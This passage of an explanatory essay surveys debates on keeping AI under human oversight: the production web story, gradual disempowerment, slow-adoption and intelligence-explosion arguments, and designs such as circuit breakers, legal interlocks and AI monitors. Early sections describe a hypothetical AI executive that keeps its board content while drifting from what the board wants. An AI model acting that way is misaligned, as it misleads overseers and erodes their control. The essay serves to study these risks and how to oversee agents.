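Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion that the production web story doesn't explain its central event. Shareholders own these companies. Competition may force every firm to automate and invest as efficiently as it can, but it doesn't determine who benefits from the proceeds. A company whose AI served its shareholders would automate just as quickly and join the same trading network, then use its wealth as they wished. If the shareholders end up with nothing, Christiano argued, the AI systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense. An AI executive that keeps its board content from day to day while moving ever further from what the board really wants is, in his view, a standard example of the failure that alignment research tries to prevent.

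He also expected aligned systems to warn their owners. An AI executive that foresaw a catastrophe could explain it to the board and ask other firms to cooperate, and those firms' own systems would have the same reason to avoid it. Carl Shulman, another participant, made a similar point about governments. By his figures, China and the United States with its NATO allies and Japan account for roughly two-fifths of the world economy, and the AI industry is even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies for far less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that the coming catastrophe would kill everyone, including them.

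Christiano also argued that preserving human values need not cost much. Suppose the average investor reinvests 99% of income, while one person reinvests 95% and spends the rest. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is smaller, about 31%. On either estimate, the person is still several thousand times richer than at the start. Competitors that spend nothing on human values would therefore gain only very slowly on those that spend a little.

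### Critch's answer and what remains in dispute

Critch conceded that the story involves a failure of bargaining, since everyone takes part in a system that everyone thinks is bad, and said he should have made this clearer. He also accepted that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run. He was worried about the early period, when small advantages might decide who leads. For example, two countries might both want to preserve human values. In the first, a business culture develops that puts efficiency ahead of those values, so gradually that no leader calls for talks about it. The culture makes the country more productive, and by the time the second country feels threatened, the first country's leaders are too weak to restrain the culture. The second country then lets a similar one grow. The AI systems do what their users want at every step, but the users who prosper are those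 who care less about keeping people in charge.

Critch also suggested that the parts of organisations devoted to production would cooperate well across borders, because agreeing to produce more is easier than agreeing on complex human values. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He argued that if American manufacturers freely shared their methods with Chinese ones, they would lose out to firms that charged for theirs, so the market should favour firms that bargain hard. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both benefited. But that is an ordinary deal between companies, and it does not explain why the owners of either one would lose control.

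They did agree that the story would stop being plausible if either alignment or coordination became much better. Critch accepted this summary from another researcher, Rohin Shah. Much of the remaining dispute is about how much effort it takes to check an automated executive. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, Critch's description seems apt, because the board gives up a quick and effective check only to keep pace with its rivals. If a proper check takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better, because the board never had reliable control over it.

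They also disagreed about whether bargaining would succeed in time. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century. Shulman thought that most of the risk would disappear if AI systems reliably tried to help their owners and did not lie to them. Both made these personal judgements in 2021 without using a model.

Hammond and colleagues support Critch on one point, that AI agents that faithfully serve different owners can still come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge. In the two-firm game, for example, an executive that loyally maximised its own firm's payoff would drop the checks. But the game does not allow the executives to make a binding agreement first, which Christiano expected capable systems to do. It therefore supports Critch only where such agreements are impossible or come too late.

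### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies, the subject of the production web story, to culture and the state. It describes a step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in all three areas, without any AI system having to seize power. Kulveit summarised the reasoning in a later essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. He argued that institutions serve people, to the extent that they do, mostly because people are useful to them, so we should expect institutions to serve people less well if human thinking stops being useful.

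In the economy, people are useful as workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and that payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. People spend their wages on what they want, which gives firms a reason to produce it. If AI does the work, people receive less money in wages, and firms have more reason to serve other automated firms. Companies that keep strict human oversight are likely to lose ground to those that delegate. Many of the taxes and safety rules that apply to human workers also don't apply to AI labour. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with even fewer people to hire.

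None of this has to make people poor. Suppose people initially receive all income, and their income then grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After 30 years they are about 2.4 times richer, but their share of total income has fallen to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe an absolute form, in which machines outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities.

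Kulveit and colleagues argue that an ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs short of people to pass it on, which limits the damage it can do. That limit would weaken if AI systems produced and spread much of the culture. Their example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies can now produce similar responses after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

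Governments depend on people for taxes and for staff, and soldiers or police officers can refuse an order. States that get their revenue from oil and barely tax their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on automated police might also have little reason to listen to its citizens. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law was.

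Kulveit and colleagues argue that the parts of society that need correcting can also influence the parts that might correct them. Voters could restrain the government, and the government could restrain companies, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both public policy and public attitudes. Similarly, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend those profits lobbying for rules that let them replace more.

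Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they rely on the state for that income while the state no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues regard mandatory human oversight and other limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs firms, the more reason they have to evade it. A country that adopts limits alone may lose power to countries that do not, so states face the same game as the two firms.

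People could lose their influence over society even if a supervisor had good reasons to approve each replacement of a person by an AI system. This makes human oversight difficult, because there may be no single decision that anyone should have stopped. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to track society-wide indicators, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. Tracking these would at least help people notice the problem.

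### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. In his Marginal Revolution blog post *Gradual Empowerment?*, he asks when humans were ever in control. He also expects ownership of AI to be widespread, because people are already copying capable models cheaply. His main objection is that he sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against humans. Any individual today would be almost powerless if the rest of society united against him, but this hardly ever happens because the others do not collude. Cowen thinks "checks and balances forever" is by far the more likely outcome.

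The objection about collusion is strong against scenarios in which AI systems conspire, but gradual disempowerment does not require a conspiracy. Someone with nothing to sell can lose his home because others outbid him, even if the bidders have never met and wish him no harm. Widespread ownership is a better defence. People who own shares in the automated economy can pay their rent without working and can vote at shareholders' meetings. This protection depends on whether they can keep their shares and whether their votes still influence what companies do, since Critch's board members also had formal authority but lacked effective control.

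On whether humans were ever in control, Kulveit and colleagues claim only that societal systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and they acknowledge that states and markets have done terrible things. They argue that even brutal regimes needed people and could not survive indefinitely without meeting some basic human needs, a limit that AI might remove.

Others doubt that the process is a separate danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the known versions depend crucially on misaligned AI, leave some people in power, or are less plausible than takeovers by power-seeking AI and coups that use AI. This partly repeats Christiano's objection to Critch, though the essay gives some consideration to a version in which the systems are moderately misaligned but do not seek power. Whether control passes to machines or to a small group matters for oversight, because if a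 few owners still command the systems, those owners can stop them, although most people would have no say in when that happens.

Another criticism accepts the mechanism but argues that institutions may already respond poorly to the public. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If that is right, there is less popular control for AI to remove than the argument suggests. But the public would also be less able to resist, because it would depend on institutions that already often failed to act on its wishes.

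## The view that slow adoption leaves people time

One reader of Critch's production web story objected that large firms can stay inefficient for years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a broader view of AI on similar observations in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term allows for large effects. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the most consequential kinds of work, however quickly the models improve, because people, organisations and laws have to change along with it. If they are right, overseers need not match the speed of the machines, because society will not hand over its important decisions that fast.

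### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three activities that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention produces methods and capabilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion is the spread of those products, as people first try them and later rearrange their work around them. In slides on the essay, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and points out that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful.

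Suppose a company trains a model that reads chest scans better than most radiologists. To use it, a hospital needs a product that connects to its patient records, copes with blurred images and warns staff when a result is doubtful. The regulator wants evidence from real patients, and some of that evidence can't be gathered until those patients recover or get worse. The hospital's insurer asks who pays if the product misses a tumour, and the radiologists have to learn which mistakes to look out for. A better model would do little to shorten this process.

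According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the lag in adoption is longest in safety-critical work, where institutions and regulators limit how fast AI is adopted. If they are right, people would have the most time to work out oversight where mistakes do the most harm.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, calls it strange that interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. The essay's thesis is about what happens after invention, so a model's strength or weakness is little evidence either way. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't address the argument about lags, which only evidence about products and adoption can test.

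### How one slow stage caps the whole

A lag in one place can hold back everything else. Suppose a process takes ten days, five for drafting and five for approval, and AI makes the drafting 100 times faster. Drafting then takes a little over an hour, but approval still takes five days, so the whole process runs only about twice as fast. However much faster the AI gets at drafting, the process can't run more than twice as fast as it originally did while approval takes five days.

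Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of the original time speeds up by a factor s, the whole process runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI makes 90% of the work (p) 100 times as fast (s), the work as a whole goes about 9 times as fast. The result depends much more on the share of the work that AI can speed up than on how fast the AI is.

The rule assumes that the stages happen in sequence and that nobody rearranges them. In the example, approval takes 99% of the remaining time, so everybody can see where the delay is.

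### Costs before gains

Even firms that are eager to reorganise around a major new technology have to retrain staff and redesign their procedures before they benefit. This work takes up people's time but produces nothing to sell, so statistics mostly don't count it as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and later rises above its old level, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

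A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a week. For two years, ten of them work on reorganisation while the other 90 make 90 units a week, so measured productivity falls by 10% and the firm loses 1,040 units of output. After that, all 100 employees make 130 units a week, and the firm needs about 35 weeks to make up the loss. An investor who judged the project after 18 months would have seen only losses.

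Electric power followed a similar course. The first American factories to adopt it often replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came decades later, in the 1920s, after manufacturers had built factories where each machine had its own motor.

The J-curve supports the view that adoption is slow, but it also makes the data harder to interpret. Flat productivity could mean that AI does little for firms, or that many firms are near the bottom of the curve. If many of them finished reorganising at about the same time, the change could come faster than people expected after years of flat figures.

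### A century in a decade

By contrast, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI would more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

The argument starts with AI research effort growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. The paper measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. The computing power available for running models increases about 2.5-fold each year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these changes mean the number of AI workers of the same ability can grow about 25-fold each year.

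Suppose people's research effort is 100 and AI's is 1. After one year the figures are 104 and 25, and after two years they are 108 and 625. AI's share would look negligible until shortly before it became dominant. According to the paper, AI is likely to match human research effort within two decades, and possibly within one.

The decade of rapid progress would begin at that point. In the paper's conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or by a factor of about ten million over the decade.

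Research progress grows more slowly than research effort because easy discoveries run out and researchers who work side by side duplicate one another's efforts. Allowing for this, the paper estimates that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, slightly less than doubling every year. It then raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments that need laboratories, materials or patients. The conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of 1,000.

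Physical experiments are an obvious slow stage, and the paper gives two main replies. First, it argues that progress is an average across fields. Drug trials may take as long as ever, but mathematics and computer science could advance quickly without waiting for them. Amdahl's law applies to stages in sequence, so this reply is reasonable but limited. Second, the paper argues that researchers with almost unlimited thinking time would design far better experiments and learn more from existing data.

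The argument's weak point is the paper's assumption that ten times as much thinking can make up for physical limits. If experiments instead cap what thinking can achieve, as approval did in the ten-day process, the extra factor of 1,000 adds almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that a century of mathematics changes few lives until it is turned into products and people adopt them.

The paper does not claim that institutions would keep up. It illustrates what would happen if they did not with a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 take place in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a very different and riskier course. In another version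 of the thought experiment, technology advances at its historical rate, but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Both sides think that institutions are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to hold technology back, whereas Forethought expects technology to advance faster than institutions can respond. At ten times the usual rate of progress, 65 years' worth of technological change would happen in the six and a half years that the EU's AI Act needs to reach its first high-risk obligations. Slow institutions can delay changes that need their approval, such as a new medicine in any country that enforces its licensing laws, but not a new kind of malicious software, which needs no approval.

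### What firms report

The US Census Bureau collects the most frequent data on AI adoption. Every two weeks it asks about 200,000 businesses, from a panel of 1.2 million, whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 24.6% said yes in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in early November 2025. Earlier figures are much lower but not comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function.

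Half of American businesses will use AI by late 2029 if the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, or by mid-2028 if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Either way, this would take years rather than decades. But the share includes businesses such as a florist who asked a chatbot to write an advertisement last week, so it doesn't measure the deep adoption in safety-critical work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

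Surveys of other groups, or with different questions, find much higher use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives predicted an average productivity gain of only 1.4% over the next three years.

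*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents, meaning it had moved beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Across all respondents, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as the year before. These are respondents' own impressions, and McKinsey sells advice on closing the gap it describes.

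About 6% of respondents reported both significant value from AI and an effect of at least 5% on profits. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the J-curve, but the group has only 92 members, and well-run companies may be better at both redesign and profit.

Firms seem to predict their use of AI better than its effects, which have so far come more slowly than they expected. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared businesses' plans with what they later reported. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and about 21% did. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had.

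A slow start helps oversight only if people use the time. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had taken part in the bank's training programme. Of the owners who used AI, only 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations, and about 74% had no formal policy on how employees could use it. The sample does not represent small businesses in general, but it shows that slow integration and weak supervision can occur together.

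### From written code to used software

Software development is a good test of this view because developers adopted AI early and their work is recorded at each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, and compared how the two groups' output changed.

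Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to the code). The gain was smaller for work further removed from typing.

| Output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

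Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to stages that still depend on human effort, such as code review. They model each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the work people add. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Suppose 1% more code initially yields 0.5% more output at the next stage, and people there do no extra work. With this elasticity, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by about 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

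Adoption by software users is another slow stage. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025. However, total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor or people take time to find them, and the data don't show which.

The study is observational, although the matching and several checks make it more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison. It also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which they can start using without having to attract customers. The estimates are for tools that still needed people at the later stages. Agents that could reliably review and release software would remove the limit in the model.

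### Longer tasks and feedback loops

Tests of AI capability show much faster change than surveys of firms do. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, whereas Forethought's paper had assumed a doubling time of about seven months. The horizon would grow from 16 hours to a month of human work, or about 167 hours, in roughly ten months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one.

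METR warns against reading too much into the longest horizons. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which is low for a product. An agent with an even chance of completing each task in a five-task project will finish the whole project about 3% of the time, unless somebody corrects its mistakes along the way.

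A more drastic possibility is that AI speeds up AI research so much that progress accelerates without any growth in researchers or computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research produces better algorithms. In simplified form, the acceleration sustains itself if

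(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and on that scale the last term is about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

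Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was only twofold, productivity rose about 4% per point. To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have had to be about ninefold.

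The estimate suggests that progress was not feeding on itself in this way during that period. But it is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The result also leaves much of Forethought's argument intact, because the conservative scenario does not need a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities would weaken that argument more. AI might improve rapidly at tasks with easily checked results, such as making algorithms more efficient, but slowly at the messier work that most of the economy depends on. AI research could then accelerate sharply while most firms noticed little, and officials who relied on adoption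 surveys would get no warning.

### Whether rivals would remove the slow stage

In the ten-day process, approval takes half the time at first, so a firm that dropped it would finish twice as fast. Once AI has made the drafting 100 times faster, dropping approval cuts the total from 5.05 days to 0.05, which is 101 times as fast. Firms would therefore have a stronger incentive to remove Narayanan and Kapoor's brake as AI sped up the rest of the process.

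Whether a delay survives competition depends on who controls it. No company can make patients respond to a drug sooner, although better simulations may reduce the number of trials. Nor can a company make customers take an interest in every app it releases. A licensing requirement holds as long as the state enforces it, though firms may move to countries that require less. But a manager who sets up an internal approval step can abolish it at any time. Human checks on AI agents are often internal steps like this, so the delays most likely to survive competition may not be the ones that give people control.

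The costs of reorganisation also protect established firms less than they seem to, because a new company has no old procedures to redesign and can build everything around agents from the start. If such companies take customers from older ones, an industry can change even though few of its existing firms do. Winning those customers is probably slow, however, judging by the app marketplaces.

In McKinsey's survey, however, the companies with the largest reported gains were more likely than others to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output. A clear rule about checks may help a company use AI more widely, but staff may also use it to decide which outputs they can stop checking, and the survey does not separate these effects. Communities can also add delays. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects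 in the first three months of 2026, despite the money at stake.

### Averages and early movers

Adoption varies widely by industry and firm size. In early May 2026, when 19.8% of U.S. firms used AI, the rate was 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance, but only about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated from later Census data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI over the winter of 2025–26 accounted for 32% of employment.

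The share of activity that AI systems carry out matters more for oversight than the share of firms that use them. Imagine 100 payment companies, of which the largest five handle 70% of all payments. If only those five let agents make payments without approval, adoption is just 5%, but most payments move at machine speed. Even if the other 95 companies are cautious, a fault at one of the five will still reach them through the payments they receive. Some trading in financial markets already happens in fractions of a second, though much of the rest of the economy moves more slowly.

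In cyber defence, slow adoption can leave people less time. Suppose a company needs 30 days to install a fix for a newly published flaw in its software. If attackers need 60 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the company has a month to spare. If AI lets attackers do it in one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. The attackers need no licence, insurer or retraining programme, so most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe apply only to the defender.

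The companies that develop AI are its earliest adopters. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents in August 2026. At that time, roughly three-quarters of American businesses had not used AI in the previous two weeks. The feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe runs mainly inside a few AI developers. Slow adoption elsewhere might eventually limit the revenue that pays for their computers, but it doesn't give anyone more time to review what these companies' agents do.

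## The view that oversight can be built into rules and machines

Companies that run thousands of agents cannot have people read everything the agents do. A third view is that people don't need to, because they can set limits in advance, have machines enforce those limits as fast as the agents act, and judge the exceptions and the results themselves.

A household fuse works this way. An electrician decides beforehand how much current a circuit can carry, and the fuse cuts the power within a fraction of a second if the current goes higher. A rule set in advance helps meet the timing condition because people do the understanding and deciding before the trouble starts. Only detection and action, which a machine can do, then have to fit into the intervention window.

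The speed of automated checks also answers part of the argument that competition removes human checks. In the freight broker example, a clerk took ten minutes to approve a quote that an agent produced in five seconds. A program that compares each quote with a minimum price might take a tenth of a second, so a broker that keeps this check loses almost no business to a rival without it.

People's workload then depends on the number of exceptions. The hypothetical company with 200 agents takes 6,000 consequential actions an hour. If rules settle 99% of them, 60 are left, which two people can review at 2 minutes each. With ten times as many agents, the company needs 20 reviewers, though two are still enough if better rules leave only 0.1% of actions unsettled. The approach therefore keeps up with growth only if people can turn recurring exceptions into new rules about as fast as the number of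 agents grows.

### A market with four layers

Tomašev and colleagues have worked out such a design for a marketplace in which agents buy and sell services from one another. Their proposal has four layers: market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. It is meant for patchwork AGI, in which general ability arises from many narrower agents, but most of the measures would suit ordinary agents too.

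They don't expect any single measure to be enough. If each of four layers stops 90% of harmful events and the layers fail independently, one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if all four rely on the same register of agents, and errors in that register let one harmful event in 100 past every layer, improving the layers in other ways can't bring the rate below one in 100.

Market design begins with insulating the market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, so that a fault inside it cannot easily spread. Agents receive outside data only through approved channels, and a person verifies payments or messages before they take effect in the real world. Complete insulation would make the market nearly useless, so Tomašev and colleagues prefer a permeable version in which the operators define and monitor every channel. They concede that there could be too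 much traffic for people to verify, which is the problem the design was supposed to solve.

Every agent also needs an identity, a cryptographic code that others can check but not forge. Before the agent may trade, the operator links this code to the agent's verified legal owner. The link extends to any agents that the first agent helps to create, so the owner cannot disown what any of them did.

Reputation systems need stable identities, because otherwise an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues propose blocking agents that break trust and requiring a bond before an agent takes on high-consequence work. Suppose an owner could gain $2,000 by cheating on a task but must post a $10,000 bond. Cheating then loses money on average if the chance of losing the bond is above 20%. In their design, an AI overseer verifies the misconduct. If it wrongly finds misconduct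 in 1% of honest tasks, honest owners lose an average of $100 per task, which may be more than the task earns.

Sending a message costs an agent's owner almost nothing, so little discourages an agent from sending millions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding a transaction cost, in the form of a tiny tax on each interaction. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends 50 messages to book a trip would cost its owner 5 cents, and one that sends ten million price queries would cost $10,000. They also propose a fee for cluttering shared databases, because clutter makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The fee would be high for an entry that is 95% redundant with existing ones.

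Finally, circuit breakers might respond to a sudden rise in trading frequency, one group of agents taking an unusual share of computing power, or a jump in the number of new tools that agents create. Responses range from slowing one group to pausing all non-essential activity until analysts have classified the anomaly. A full pause contains a fault before it spreads, but it also stops legitimate activity.

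The agent safety layer sets conditions for entering the market. An agent must pass tests of its resistance to hostile inputs, run in its own restricted environment, and let authorised overseers interrupt it. The interruption must also apply to any tasks the agent has handed to other agents, and the work must be able to resume safely if it was a false alarm.

Monitoring software checks the whole market for risks that don't appear in any single agent. Certified human overseers from several independent organisations can investigate and intervene, using standard logs to reconstruct what went wrong. Regulation adds legal liability for harm that a group of agents causes together, much as corporate law holds a firm liable for what its employees do. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without adequate safeguards, which would keep those agents out of any market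 that required insurance.

### Who can stop an agent

The four-layer design assumes that somebody has authority over the whole market. Reid and colleagues examine what happens when nobody does, and distinguish three tiers of governance by the rules that all the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who can stop an agent | Controls that the deploying organisation loses |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation, for every agent in the system | None in principle, though staff may be too slow to use them |
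| Several organisations under shared rules | Each organisation for its own agents; the shared platform can suspend or slow others if the rules allow | Inspecting, testing or stopping other organisations' agents; reversing a completed deal alone |
| The open internet | Each organisation for its own agents only | Also a guaranteed register, a common log, a dispute process and a halt that covers everyone |

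Within one organisation, simple rules can prevent many errors before any person is involved. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as ordinary text. A booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the agents had to use a form instead, the empty fields for airport and cabin class would make the booking agent stop and ask for the missing details.

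When several organisations share a platform, each loses control over part of the system. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both countries follow a common framework. In their example for agents, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000. While the agent negotiates over several days, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees a deal above the new limit with another company's agent. The manager can switch the agent off but cannot cancel the deal, and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

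A shared rule could have restored some of the lost control. If deals on the platform become final only after 24 hours, the manager has a day to object, even if the agents agreed in seconds. This clearance period slows everyone down, but since all participants follow the same rule, no company falls behind a faster competitor on that platform.

On the open internet, nobody can impose such a rule. An owner can still cap its own agents' spending and treat every stranger as untrustworthy, or restrict its agents to tasks so narrow that little can go wrong. But the owner may not know how many parties its agents are dealing with. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per person. A reputation system that counted each agent as an independent source would be easy to manipulate.

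No single operator can halt a fault that spreads across several platforms. Reid and colleagues point out that the components of a circuit breaker that works across platforms are well understood, but that no standards body has brought the operators together to build one. It is also unclear whether an operator that triggered a halt would be legally liable for the resulting losses. Reid and colleagues see a possible model for agent identity in Let's Encrypt, a free service that made secure web connections nearly universal by issuing certificates automatically, but agents have no comparable issuer.

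A company may also be in a different tier from the one it planned for. If it builds a customer-service agent for human customers and some customers send their own agents instead, part of the system is then outside the company's control, even if no one notices.

### Legal limits that machines can check

Someone has to set the limits, and many already exist as law. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and has access to a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The researchers Nicholas Jennings, Michael Wooldridge and Gopal Ramchurn see the same gap, and in October 2026 they asked Britain's AI minister for standards by which an agent can "prove whom it acts for".

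Under the proposal, a company first registers its agent, tying it to a person or organisation that a court can hold responsible. The company then writes the agent's authority into "smart legal instruments", legal documents that software can evaluate. Before the agent acts, a component called the legal interlock checks the proposed act against these documents and the law in force at that moment. It can refuse the act or escalate it to a person, with a description of the act and the chain of authority behind it. People see only the cases that the instruments cannot resolve. If the company revokes the agent's authority, the agents whose authority depends on it, including registered copies, lose theirs too.

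This would have helped the manager whose agent overspent, because the interlock would have applied the corrected limit when the agent tried to close the deal. But a spending limit is unusually easy to check. What counts as "reasonable" notice depends on the circumstances, and lawyers may disagree about it. The proposal has fixed clauses and also "semantic evaluation" for clauses that need interpretation. Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 acts a day and 5% of them depend on such a clause. If the interlock escalates them all, and each takes a lawyer 20 minutes, the company needs 21 lawyers working eight-hour days. If software interprets the clauses instead, the company is relying on an AI overseer that may make errors.

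Blycha and colleagues have not yet shown that the architecture works in practice. They describe a simulation as upcoming and list empirical validation among the open questions. Unregistered agents are another difficulty. Public bodies and companies could refuse to deal with them, as the paper recommends, but nobody can trace an agent whose creator left no record. A country's register can govern a smaller share of agents the longer the country waits to set it up.

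### How many alarms an AI overseer raises

Rules cannot settle every case in advance, so most versions of this view also rely on AI overseers. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends automated monitors that follow an agent's actions as they happen, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call a person. People from companies, universities and civil society wrote the report.

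It bases the amount of monitoring an agent needs on the stakes, whether people can reverse the action, and what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that drafts biographies needs only light monitoring, because a mistake matters little and anyone can rewrite the text. An agent that transfers money or deletes records needs a check before it acts. One that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions also needs checks across many steps, because a failure may build up gradually.

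Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. If a task costs $1 in computing and the monitor adds another $1, a firm can halve its costs by dropping the monitor, so competition again pushes firms to do so. Monitoring only the riskiest tenth of the work might add 10 cents. Partnership on AI also warns that a poorly calibrated monitor can overwhelm the people who receive its alarms.

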